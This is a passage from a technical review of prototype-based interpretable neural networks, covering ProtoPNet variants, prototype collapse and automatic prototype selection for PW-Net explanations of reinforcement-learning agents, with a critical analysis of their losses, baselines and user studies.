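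The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest local vector from a training image of the same species, so each prototype the network uses corresponds to part of an image that a person can see. The third stage adjusts the last layer and pushes most of the negative weights towards zero, so that the scores depend mainly on which prototypes the bird resembles.

Projection can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least $20\ln 2 \approx 13.9$ points. In their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarities for the head and wing, 6.499 and 4.392, add up to only 10.9, so the theorem may apply to few photographs. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*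 (2023) reports that accuracy drops after projection in earlier models.

On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was based on, and it was more accurate with two older encoders.

### What the losses leave open

ProtoPNet has some protection against outliers because its similarity function is almost flat at large distances. Increasing the squared distance from 4 to 5 changes the similarity by only 0.04, while increasing it from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the similarity by 2.2. A distant patch therefore has little influence on a prototype through the classification error. The cluster cost uses plain squared distance, so it doesn't limit the influence of distant patches in this way. But it counts only the best-matching patch of each image, so a sparrow in a strange pose does no harm if its head looks normal.

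If a class contains several groups, the cluster cost is lower when each group has a prototype near it. Male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so if all the prototypes lay near male patches, the female photographs would raise the cost. The encoder can also lower the cost by giving male and female heads almost the same vector. One prototype then covers both, and if projection selects a male patch, a person cannot tell from it that the prototype also covers females.

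The loss also has no term that requires the ten prototypes of a class to differ. If every sparrow photograph has a patch near the head prototype, ten copies of that prototype satisfy the cluster cost as well as one copy and nine other parts. The copies may even give a lower classification error. Suppose a head prototype scores 4 on sparrows and 1 on other birds, and a wing prototype scores 3 and 2. Ten head prototypes make the total sparrow score 30 points higher for a sparrow than for another bird, while five heads and five wings make it only 20 points higher. Variety helps mainly when some photographs hide the head or when another species has a similar one.

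Prototypes can also show the background. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype usually shows background when its nearest training patches come from several species, and they remove such prototypes automatically. But the background can help a network classify an image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a network on five species and found albatross prototypes that showed the surface of the sea. Although these prototypes depict an albatross poorly, they are good evidence about the network, which evidently used the sea to recognise the bird.

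### Prototypes near the class boundary

Wang and colleagues object that ProtoPNet's losses push prototypes away from the boundary between classes, towards easy cases. They call these "trivial prototypes" and contrast them with support vectors, the training examples near the boundary that determine a support vector machine's decisions.

ST-ProtoPNet has two branches that share most of an encoder. One branch learns trivial prototypes, and the other learns "support prototypes" with a closeness loss. For each pair of classes, this loss finds the two least similar prototypes and increases their dot product. The network adds the class scores of the two branches.

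| Network, with a ResNet34 encoder | Accuracy on cropped birds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 78.6% |
| Trivial prototypes only | 82.5% |
| Support prototypes only | 83.0% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 83.5% |

Trivial prototypes already achieve most of the gain over ProtoPNet, so that gain must come from other changes, such as a different similarity measure and a penalty on prototypes of one class that point in similar directions. Moving prototypes to the boundary adds about half a percentage point. Combining trivial and support prototypes works slightly better than using two branches of the same kind, which reached 82.7% with trivial prototypes and 83.0% with support prototypes.

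Wang and colleagues also measured the average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes. It was 0.65 for support prototypes, compared with 0.86 for the image patches nearest to them. For trivial prototypes it was 1.00, compared with 0.95 for their nearest patches. Training had moved the support prototypes towards the other classes and the trivial prototypes away from them, so neither kind was in the middle of the patches it represented.

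The support prototypes showed more of the bird and less of its surroundings. Average activation outside the bird was 29% of that inside it, compared with 34% for trivial prototypes and 37% for ProtoPNet. Support prototypes also show the difficult cases that Bien and Tibshirani's covering method tends to leave out, but they are by design a poor guide to what a typical member of the class looks like.

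### Prototypes that carry a spread

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) describes Gaussian prototypes, which have a covariance matrix as well as a centre. The covariance matrix represents how far the patches spread around the centre, which a single vector does not. The similarity of a patch to the prototype is its probability density under that Gaussian.

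With such prototypes, a patch can be more similar to a prototype that is farther away. In one dimension, suppose prototype A is at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and prototype B is at 10 with a standard deviation of 5. A patch at 4 is closer to A, but its density is 0.0001 under A and 0.039 under B. A person who saw only the patches at the centers of A and B would expect it to be more similar to A.

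MGProto, the method in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, models the patches of each class as a mixture of Gaussians. It finds their centres with a modified form of expectation-maximisation, which is similar to k-means but lets a patch belong partly to several groups. MGProto fixes the spread of the Gaussians in advance and adds a term that keeps the centres apart. Modelling the patches this way brings prototypes back towards regions where the data are dense, and the prototypes most important to MGProto's predictions do lie in such regions.

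*ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, 2026) takes the same approach with whole images and a decoder. Its prototypes are the components of a Gaussian mixture that approximates the distribution of the training embeddings. With 30 prototypes for handwritten digits, the digit 2 gets more than one. According to the paper, earlier models of this type needed separate diversity or orthogonality constraints because they did not represent the distribution of their embeddings properly.

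Li, Rudolf and colleagues propose HyperPG, which can represent a class that surrounds an empty centre. Each prototype has an anchor direction $\alpha$, a preferred cosine $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The similarity of an embedding $z$ is highest when the cosine between $z$ and $\alpha$ equals $\mu$, and falls off on either side like a Gaussian. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the best matches form a ring at 60 degrees from the anchor. It would take many ordinary prototypes to cover such a ring.

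The anchor is then a bad example of what the prototype detects. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a patch at the anchor is five standard deviations from the preferred cosine, and its similarity is about four millionths of the maximum. An explanation would have to show several patches from around the ring. The mean of a circular class has the same problem, except that here the network uses the empty centre correctly.

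### When the nearest prototype does not decide the class

Saralajew and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet and most of its successors end in a radial basis function (RBF) network, a 1980s design that computes a weighted sum of functions, each depending only on the distance to a centre. If the weights are unrestricted, a prototype with low similarity to the input can outweigh one with high similarity.

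Their main example is PIPNet, a 2023 network that learns prototypes of image parts. On the bird photographs, its average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. A similarity of 0.5 to a blue jay part would contribute 7.05 points, more than the 6.09 from a similarity of 0.7 to a green jay part. In a real case, PIPNet classified a fish crow as a raven. The most similar prototype, a pattern of feathers, correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar one, a hooked beak, had a larger weight.

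Saralajew and colleagues replace the last layer with one in which every number is a probability. Their method, classification-by-components (CBC), uses prototypes that do not belong to any one class, called components. For each class $c$ and component $k$, the network learns a share $b_{c,k}$, with the shares of a class adding up to 1, and the probability $r_{c,k}$ that the component should be present. If $d_k$ is the probability that the image contains component $k$, the class score is

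$$p_c = \sum_k b_{c,k}\,\bigl[\,r_{c,k}\,d_k + (1-r_{c,k})(1-d_k)\,\bigr].$$

The second product counts the absence of a component as evidence. One of the paper's examples is the vermilion flycatcher, a red bird that resembles a cardinal but has a narrow beak instead of a broad one. Suppose the narrow beak has a share of 0.6 and should be present, and the broad beak has a share of 0.4 and should be absent. If the network detects them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the score for "flycatcher" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

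CBC classified 87.8% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.3% for PIPNet. When Saralajew and colleagues kept CBC's restricted weights but allowed only evidence from components that are present, its accuracy fell to 28.6%. On photographs of cars, it fell from 93.0% to 25.3%. PIPNet also uses only present components, so such evidence can be enough when the weights are unrestricted. But with the restricted weights, which a person can compare, the network relied heavily on the absence of components, which a row of similar-looking patches cannot show.

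CBC has no loss terms that draw components towards training examples or keep the components apart. Saralajew and colleagues describe it as only partially interpretable because its probabilities explain only the last step.

### Prototype collapse

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that the prototypes of a class usually repeat the same concepts. A person might see ten pictures of a sparrow's head and none of its wings or tail.

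Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that ordinary training makes this inevitable. They assume that neural collapse contracts not only a class's embeddings but also the local vectors of all its patches. If every patch of every sparrow has nearly the same vector $\mu_c$, a prototype can match sparrows well only by moving there too, so all the prototypes of the class converge:

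$$p_{c,k} \to \mu_c \quad\text{for every } k .$$

If this account is right, ten learned prototypes all end up equal to the class mean, which they were meant to improve on. Projection would then replace each one with the training patch nearest the mean, which is the medoid under squared distance.

The assumption about patches is much stronger than neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues studied the single vector that enters the last layer, which in many networks is an average over all patches. Suppose every sparrow photograph has a head patch at (2, 0) and a wing patch at (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1) in every photograph, so the averaged embeddings have collapsed completely even though the head and wing patches still differ from each other.

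In ProtoPNet, the last layer receives a list of similarity scores. If these lists collapsed, all sparrows would get the same list, which ten different prototypes can produce just as well as ten copies of one prototype. If the patches collapsed completely, the heatmaps would be flat, because each prototype would match sky, head and wing equally, but ProtoPNet's heatmaps pick out heads and wings. Jia and colleagues do not report how far the patches had contracted in any of the networks they compare.

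Partial contraction may still contribute to the problem, but duplicates can arise without it. The sparrow example with ten heads had distinct patches, and the copies still gave a better score. Saralajew and colleagues, too, saw components converge to the same point in large versions of their model that had no encoder. The inputs there could not contract, since training had no way to move them. (Those models used a different loss from cross-entropy.)

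### Forcing the prototypes apart

Jia and colleagues prevent duplicates with a constraint. In their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), the prototypes $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of a class must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Mathematicians call the set of all such orthonormal systems a Stiefel manifold. It is a space of possible prototype sets and has nothing to do with the data manifold. After each training step, the algorithm returns the prototypes to this set, so two of them can never coincide. The class score is

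$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k\,\max_r\,(u_k\cdot h_r)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_k \ge 0$ is a learned weight. A penalty drives unnecessary weights to exactly zero. Each class starts with ten prototypes, and most bird images end up using three and most car images four. Two more penalties encourage each prototype to respond to a small region and different prototypes to respond to different regions.

The score rewards the encoder for keeping patches different. With all weights equal to 1 and patches of length 1, identical patches add at most 1 to the score in total, while ten patches that each lie along a different prototype add 10. This may explain AMP's results better than the argument about neural collapse. If all patches had collapsed to one vector, the constraint would not help much, because every prototype would be compared with the same patch.

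Jia and colleagues trained versions of AMP, each with one part removed. The table gives their results on bird photographs, with ProtoPNet for comparison. Consistency measures how often a prototype marks the same body part in different images. For the deletion score, they removed the most strongly activated pixels step by step and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. A lower score means a more faithful heatmap.

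| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 56.0 | 6.20 |
| AMP without right angles | 85.2% | 65.0 | 4.95 |
| AMP without the small-region penalty | 87.0% | 73.2 | 3.92 |
| AMP without learned weights | 87.9% | 75.8 | 3.55 |
| AMP without the overlap penalty | 88.1% | 74.6 | 3.60 |
| AMP | 88.4% | 76.8 | 3.45 |

The constraint accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points by which AMP is more accurate than ProtoPNet, but only a little over half of the improvement in consistency and in the deletion score. AMP was also more accurate than MGProto (86.6%) and slightly less accurate than the best network without prototypes (89.2%). Its lead in the deletion score over the next-best prototype network, which scored 3.80, is smaller than the reported margins of error.

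The deletion score does not directly test whether the prototypes are distinct. If a network recognises sparrows only by their heads, ten copies of a head prototype will produce a heatmap that marks the decisive pixels and scores well. Consistency does not penalise copies either, since all ten can reliably mark the head.

Orthogonal prototypes also do not necessarily represent different concepts. Take a patch at (3, 1) and two prototypes along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared dot products are 9 and 1, which add up to 10. Rotating both prototypes by 45 degrees gives 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. For a single patch and equal weights, the class score is therefore the same for every rotation, so classification does not determine which pair of prototypes the network should learn. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add the two penalties on regions to reduce it. Those penalties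 favour separate places in the image, but these can still be neighbouring patches of the same wing.

Parts that people regard as different may have similar vectors. The head and wing of a brown bird share a colour, so their patches might be at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Two prototypes at right angles can't match both patches exactly. The closest such pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a cosine of 0.89 to its patch. AMP displays the training patch that has the largest squared dot product with the prototype, but computes with the prototype itself, so the patch shown differs from the vector used. ProtoPNet's projection avoids this mismatch.

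Fifty people rated the explanations, and AMP's scored higher than ProtoPNet's for showing a variety of parts, giving enough evidence to recognise the object and leaving out unnecessary parts. The raters were not asked to predict what the network would do with a new image.

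## Selecting prototypes with local linear patches of the manifold

Vamshi and Yang also learn their prototypes by training, but separately from the network that uses them. They first search the embeddings of a trained agent for one representative situation per action. They then use these situations as fixed prototypes in PW-Net, a network that imitates the agent.

### PW-Net

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network) in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. It keeps the trained agent's encoder and replaces the last layer with comparisons to a few chosen situations, called prototypes. For a driving game, a person picks separate situations that show turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking. The person also sets the weights that connect each prototype to the car's controls.

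Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe the calculation. For each action $i$ and each of its prototypes $j$, a separate linear layer turns the embedding $z$ of the current state into a vector $z_{i,j}$, and PW-Net compares this vector with the prototype $p_{i,j}$ using ProtoPNet's similarity, which is high at small distances. The output for the action is

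$$a'_i = \sum_{j} W'_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sim}(z_{i,j},\,p_{i,j}).$$

Suppose the steering output weights similarity to the right-turn prototype by 1 and similarity to the left-turn prototype by −1. If the car's situation is at squared distances of 9 and 0.1 from these prototypes, the similarities are about 0.1 and 2.4. The steering output is then 0.1 − 2.4 = −2.3, and the car turns left because its situation is more similar to the left-turn prototype.

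Training adjusts only the separate linear layers, with the goal of reproducing the original agent's actions. The result is a second agent that computes with prototypes a person chose. In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than standard explanation methods or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent where it works but not where it fails.

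Vamshi and Yang want to choose prototypes without a person, because choosing them by hand takes expertise and is often inconsistent from one simulation to another. In some simulations, there is also nothing for a person to look at. For example, a state in Humanoid Standup is a long list of physical measurements, and the agent has 17 controls.

### Labelling states by action

Vamshi and Yang run the trained agent and record its embedding and action at every step. The embeddings have roughly 100 entries. The class label is the chosen action when the game has a fixed list of actions, or the control with the largest absolute value when the controls are continuous.

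Left and right are separate classes in Car Racing, but in the other simulations with continuous controls, taking absolute values puts opposite movements in the same class. For example, a class for the simulated body's knee would contain states in which the knee bends or straightens. Such a class may well have two groups of embeddings, but the method selects only one prototype for it.

It is also unclear how PW-Net could produce both movements from that prototype. Similarities are never negative, so in the formula above, one prototype with a fixed weight can move a control in only one direction. The network must contain something else, such as an added constant, that Vamshi and Yang do not describe.

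### Growing a patch

Bhatnagar and Ahuja (2024) developed the geometric part of the method in *Piecewise-Linear Manifolds for Deep Metric Learning* to recognise similar images without labels. They approximate the curved data manifold with many small, flat, $m$-dimensional patches.

To build the patch around a point, the algorithm starts with the point and its $m-1$ nearest neighbours, which a flat $m$-dimensional patch fits exactly. It then adds the next nearest neighbour, uses principal component analysis to fit a new patch to the enlarged set, and checks how well the patch reconstructs every point in the set. If the reconstruction quality is above a threshold $T$, the neighbour stays in the set. Otherwise the algorithm leaves it out and tries the next one. Both papers use three-dimensional patches and a threshold of 90%.

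For example, a one-dimensional patch in the plane might start at (0, 0), with neighbours at (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and (2, 0). The algorithm accepts (1, 0) first, because a line fits any two points. With (0, 1.5) added, the best line accounts for only 80% of the variation, so the algorithm rejects that point. It then accepts (2, 0), which is farther away but lies on the same line as (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the patch follows the local direction of the data rather than just collecting the nearest points.

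Bhatnagar and Ahuja tested whether such patches group images of the same kind by measuring label purity, which usually means the share of a group's members that have its most common label. On bird photographs, purity was 0.67 for the patches, 0.49 for hierarchical clustering and 0.38 for k-means. The patches also did best on cars and on products sold online. Part of this advantage may come from size, since small groups of close neighbours tend to be purer than large clusters. About a third of a typical bird patch still belonged to species other than its most common one.

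The patches depend on which points are in a training batch. Bhatnagar and Ahuja fill each batch with randomly chosen images and their nearest neighbours, because a random batch contains too few points that are close together. Vamshi and Yang use batches of 128 states and do not mention this precaution. If their batches are random samples from a long recording, the nearest neighbours within a batch may be far apart, and a flat patch through them may cut across the curve it should follow.

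### Similarity along and off a patch

Each patch provides a measure of how similar other points are to the point at its origin. To compare $z_i$ with $z_j$, the method projects $z_i$ onto the patch of $z_j$. Let $o$ be the distance from $z_i$ to its projection, and $p$ the distance from the projection to $z_j$. Vamshi and Yang define the similarity as

$$s'(z_i,z_j) = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}} .$$

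With exponents $N_\alpha = 4$ and $N_\beta = 0.5$, a point 0.5 away along the patch has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$, while a point 0.5 away at right angles to the patch has one of $1/1.25^4 \approx 0.41$. The idea is that neighbouring points already vary along the patch, so a difference in that direction is ordinary, but a point off the patch has a feature its neighbours lack. Because $z_i$ and $z_j$ have different patches, the method computes the similarity once with each patch and averages the two to get $s(z_i,z_j)$.

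Bhatnagar and Ahuja use $1+o/2$ where Vamshi and Yang use $1+o^2$. Both formulas give 0.41 at a distance of 0.5 off the patch, but they differ at short range. At a distance of 0.1, Vamshi and Yang's formula gives 0.96 off the patch and 0.95 along it. Points off the patch therefore count as slightly more similar than points along it, and this happens at all distances below about 0.12. Bhatnagar and Ahuja's formula gives 0.82 for a point 0.1 off the patch, and at every distance it penalises leaving the patch more heavily than moving along it.

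Vamshi and Yang use the similarities to train a small network $h_\theta$, a single linear layer followed by normalisation and a function that sets negative values to zero. It compresses each embedding to 50 numbers. The manifold loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\delta\,\bigl(1-s(z_i,z_j)\bigr) - \lVert h_\theta(z_i)-h_\theta(z_j)\rVert\Bigr)^2 ,$$

with $\delta = 2$. A pair with a similarity of 0.82 has a target distance of about 0.37, and a pair with a similarity of 0.41 has a target distance of about 1.18. If both pairs start 0.5 apart, training pulls the pair on the same patch together and pushes the other pair apart.

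### The proxy loss

The manifold loss ignores the action labels, so it can pull together two states in which the agent acts differently. Another loss separates the actions. Each class has a proxy, a trainable vector $\theta_q$ initialized at random. Training should pull the examples of the class towards this proxy and push all other examples away from it.

Vamshi and Yang adapt a standard loss called Proxy Anchor, replacing its cosine similarity with Euclidean distance. Let $d$ be the distance between an example and the proxy, $\alpha$ a factor that controls how sharply the loss reacts, and $\epsilon$ a margin. As printed in their paper, the term for a class's own examples is

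$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{own}} e^{-\alpha(d-\epsilon)}\Bigr).$$

This term shrinks as the examples move away from their proxy. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a single example adds 0.69 to the loss at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.007 at a distance of 0.6, so training would push it away. The term for other classes would wrongly pull their examples toward the proxy. The error probably arose when similarity was replaced with distance but the two signs were not flipped, even though similarity is high for close points and distance is low.

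Vamshi and Yang write that the loss clusters examples of the same class and separates different classes. The form that fits this description is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PA}} = \frac{1}{|\Theta_+|}\sum_{\theta_q\in\Theta_+}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{own}} e^{\alpha(d-\epsilon)}\Bigr) + \frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta_q\in\Theta}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{other}} e^{-\alpha(d-\epsilon)}\Bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of all proxies and $\Theta_+$ contains those whose class occurs in the current batch. This formula is an inference from their wording, not one that they print. With it, the example adds 0.69 at a distance of 0.1 and 5.0 at a distance of 0.6.

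Even in this form, the loss is still sensitive to outliers, because the exponential gives the most influence to the example farthest from the proxy. For the class with examples at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and $\alpha = 10$, the own-class term is smallest when the proxy is at about 20.5, halfway between the two extremes. The mean of this class is 10 and its medoid is 3. The training example nearest to the proxy is 4, at the edge of the main group.

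The full method should do better than this, because $h_\theta$ can learn to place the outlier closer to the rest of its class, and an outlier affects only the batches that contain it. Still, the loss gives extra weight to the examples that Vamshi and Yang say distort the mean.

Two groups in one class cause a similar problem, because the class has only one proxy. For the examples at −11, −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11, the best position for the proxy is 0, and the nearest example is 9 or −9, as with the medoid. During training, the proxy loss pulls both groups towards one point, while the manifold loss pushes them apart if they lie on different patches.

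### From a proxy to a real state

Training minimises the sum of the two losses over 200 passes through the data. Because the proxies move erratically, Vamshi and Yang also keep a running average of each one, updated as

$$\theta_m \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_m + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_q ,$$

where a momentum $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the average change slowly. When training ends, the recorded state whose 50-number vector is nearest to $\theta_m$ becomes the prototype of the class. The whole selection takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two if the similarities are computed in parallel.

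PW-Net then receives the selected states and trains its own linear layers to compare new states with them. It does not use the patches, the manifold similarity or the proxies to make decisions. In Car Racing, the geometry only determines which four states serve as prototypes. PW-Net may treat a new state as similar to a prototype even if the two lie on different patches.

### Rewards in six simulations

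Vamshi and Yang compared their prototypes with other choices in six simulations. Besides Car Racing, Pong, Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, they used Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot has to walk, and Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land. The table gives the average rewards, where higher (or less negative) is better.

| Simulation | PW-Net, Vamshi and Yang's prototypes | PW-Net, other prototypes | K-means | Original agent |
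|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | −1.56 ± 0.81 | 219.56 ± 0.85 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | −105.68 ± 0.54 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,113 ± 840 | 74,980 ± 817 | not reported | 74,931 ± 838 |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | −19.47 ± 2.49 | 12.07 ± 0.39 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | −423.41 ± 97.85 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |
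| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | not reported | −85.54 ± 3.37 |

The paper describes the margins as standard deviations in one passage and as standard errors in another. In either case, PW-Net does about as well with automatically selected prototypes as with the alternatives, so a developer does not need a person to pick the prototypes. The results give little reason to think that the new prototypes are better, because the gap between the two versions of PW-Net is smaller than the margins in four simulations and barely larger in Bipedal Walker.

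Pong is the exception, with a lead of more than four points. But Vamshi and Yang could not recreate PW-Net's human-chosen prototypes, so they took the figure of 10.72 from the earlier work on PW-Net rather than running both versions under the same conditions.

### What the new prototypes were compared with

People had picked prototypes by eye only for Car Racing and Pong. For the other four simulations, Vamshi and Yang give two different accounts of the baseline. When presenting the results, they write that they used class means for Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, as PW-Net's creators had done for Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander. Later they write that, for all four, they wrote down an idealised action, with one control at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0, and used the recorded state whose action was closest to it.

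If the baseline used class means, the nearly equal rewards in Humanoid Standup and Acrobot are evidence that a class mean works as well inside PW-Net as a prototype chosen with patches. If it used idealised actions instead, the experiments don't test class means, but they do show that a very simple rule that ignores the embeddings can find prototypes that work.

The k-means baseline is weaker evidence against simple statistics than its Pong score suggests. That score, −19.47, is close to the worst possible result, −21. Vamshi and Yang explain that this baseline uses the cluster centres within each action class. With one cluster per class, the centre is the class mean. On their first description, then, the same kind of prototype scored 308 in Bipedal Walker as a class mean and −106 as a k-means centre, so the location of the prototypes cannot explain the difference.

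A more plausible explanation is that the baseline uses its centres differently. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the instructions for PW-Net's code, lists separate programs for k-means and PW-Net. If the k-means program copies the action associated with the nearest centre, without PW-Net's trained layers, its failure is very little evidence on whether the centres are good prototypes. That difference would also contradict Vamshi and Yang's statement that the methods differ only in how they select prototypes.

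Borzillo and colleagues provide evidence that k-means centres can work. Their Shared-PW-Net starts from the centres of k-means clusters within each action, trains these prototypes further, and regularly replaces them with real states. It earned rewards of 219.35 in Car Racing and 13.03 in Pong, compared with 218.41 and 11.94 for the original agents. Starting from k-means centres mattered most in Car Racing with four prototypes, where it earned 219.20, compared with 211.48 for random starting points.

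Borzillo and colleagues' result also weakens one of Vamshi and Yang's reasons for selecting prototypes in a separate stage. They cite the poor results of PW-Net*, a variant that learns its prototypes while learning to act, which scored −10.23 in Car Racing. Borzillo and colleagues' version of PW-Net* scored 112.05 in the same game, and Shared-PW-Net, which also learns both together, matched the original agent. The poor results therefore seem to come from the particular variant rather than from learning prototypes and actions together.

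### Reward and agreement with the original agent

If PW-Net is supposed to explain an existing agent, it should choose the same actions. Reward doesn't measure this, since two agents can win equally often by playing differently. Borzillo and colleagues measured both reward and how closely the actions matched. For Pong, they counted how often each network chose the original agent's action, and for Car Racing, they averaged the squared difference between each network's actions and the original agent's.

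| Network | Car Racing reward | Difference from original actions | Pong reward | Same action as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| Original agent | 218.41 | 0 | 11.94 | 100% |

In Car Racing, the two networks earned almost the same reward, but Shared-PW-Net differed from the original seven times as much as the other network did. In Pong, they agreed with the original about equally often, but one scored lower than the original and the other scored higher. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because several of the game's six actions have the same effect on the paddle.

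Vamshi and Yang report only rewards. In Pong, PW-Net scored 14.96 and the original agent 12.07, a difference well outside the margins, so the two must act differently in some situations. Vamshi and Yang suggest that prototypes can help a network generalise better than the agent it imitates. That would be useful if PW-Net were to replace the agent, but it also means that some of PW-Net's explanations concern moves the original would not have made, which is a problem for someone who wants to understand the original. The rewards are close in the other five simulations, but the actions may still differ.

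### Varying the settings

Vamshi and Yang also tested how the settings affect reward in Bipedal Walker and Pong. Rewards fell as the patch dimension increased from 2 to 8, and rose as the reconstruction threshold increased from 70% to 95%. Rewards also rose with a stronger penalty for leaving the patch, but fell with a stronger penalty for distance along it. They tended to rise with the proxy loss's sharpness $\alpha$, although a sharper loss gives outliers more influence. The margin $\epsilon$ and the scale $\delta$ had little effect.

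Several of these trends agree with Bhatnagar and Ahuja's experiments on finding images of the same kind. Patches with many dimensions also did worse in those experiments, probably because a batch contains too few close neighbours to fit them. Performance dropped by about 10% when the two exponents were equal, so treating the directions along and off a patch differently improved their measure of similarity.

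However, Vamshi and Yang did not test their method without the manifold loss, so it is unclear whether the patches improve on the proxy loss alone. This test would be particularly useful because the results with simpler baselines suggest that PW-Net's trained layers may compensate for poorly chosen prototypes.

Vamshi and Yang varied the number of prototypes. In Bipedal Walker, rewards rose with more prototypes and then levelled off. In Pong, rewards rose at first and later fell, and they attribute the fall to noise in the embeddings of screen images. Using more than one prototype per action therefore helped in both simulations, at least up to a point. But the method they describe trains one proxy per class, and they do not explain how they obtained the additional prototypes or made sure these differed from one another.

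### Several situations for one action

*ProtoX* (2022) deals more directly with agents' actions that have several causes. It divides an agent's behaviour into scenarios and represents each by a typical state. It considers both how similar two states look and whether they belong to the same scenario, so it can explain why an agent takes the same action in states that look different. Given *ProtoX*, Vamshi and Yang's claim that their work is among the first to discover prototypes for such agents automatically needs qualifying.

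In Shared-PW-Net, each action has two or three slots, which training fills from a common pool of prototypes. A penalty discourages using the same prototype twice for one action. In the Car Racing network that Borzillo and colleagues examined, steering had one prototype for left turns and two for right turns. The two right-turn prototypes also served for braking, which fits the car's slowing down before a bend. A person who saw only one prototype per action would miss this connection.

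*This State Looks Like That* (2026) trains an agent with prototypes built in, instead of imitating an already trained agent. Each prototype stands for a cluster of states and has its own range of likely actions. The agent mixes these actions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. Because prototypes represent situations rather than actions, braking before a bend and braking after a skid could belong to different prototypes. The agent performed as well as one trained with the same algorithm but without prototypes.

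### The user study

Vamshi and Yang tested their explanations on two groups of 25 people, using Car Racing because its images are easy to understand. One group saw the selected prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

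Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the car handled all of them safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. The groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. For the modified ones, people who had seen the prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings, while the others tended to overestimate safety. Vamshi and Yang show the distributions of the ratings but report no statistical test.

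The study is reasonable evidence that the pictures helped people expect failures. It is weaker evidence that people understood how the agent decides, because every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one was unsafe. Someone could do well by distrusting any scene that looked unlike the prototype pictures. Including unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely would have distinguished this strategy from understanding. The comparison group also saw no examples of the agent's usual behaviour, so four random pictures of ordinary driving might have been enough to produce the benefit.

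Kenny and Shah have since moved from a driving game to a real self-driving car. Their newer system, CW-Net, explains the car's behaviour using concepts people understand, and it helped the driver predict what the car would do. Shah told MIT News in September 2026 that such explanations could also help engineers improve the technology.

Vamshi and Yang's participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each prototype represented its action. The automatically selected and human-chosen prototypes received similar ratings for acceleration, but participants slightly preferred the human choices for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang consider the differences marginal and conclude that their method's prototypes are about as easy to interpret as the human choices. Participants did not rate class means or medoids.

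## Measuring similarity along the manifold

Vamshi and Yang use local linear patches to choose prototypes, but PW-Net then compares new states with these prototypes by straight-line distance. A network can also use the manifold for the comparison, by measuring the distance between two embeddings along it.

### Averaging along a curve

Suppose the embeddings of a class lie evenly along a circle of radius 1 that has a small gap. The points on either side of the gap are 0.2 apart in a straight line but about 6.1 apart along the curve. Geodesic distance, which is measured along the curve, therefore makes these two points the most different members of the class, even though they are close neighbours by straight-line distance.

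If a network has a linear head, straight-line distance between embeddings is closer than geodesic distance to what the network computes. The head gives similar scores to two embeddings that are only 0.2 apart, however long the path between them along the manifold is. Geodesic distance can explain a decision directly only if the network uses it.

The Fréchet mean extends the class mean to curved spaces. It is the point of the manifold $\mathcal M$ with the smallest total squared geodesic distance to the examples:

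$$m_F = \arg\min_{u\in\mathcal M}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathcal M}(u, z_i)^2 .$$

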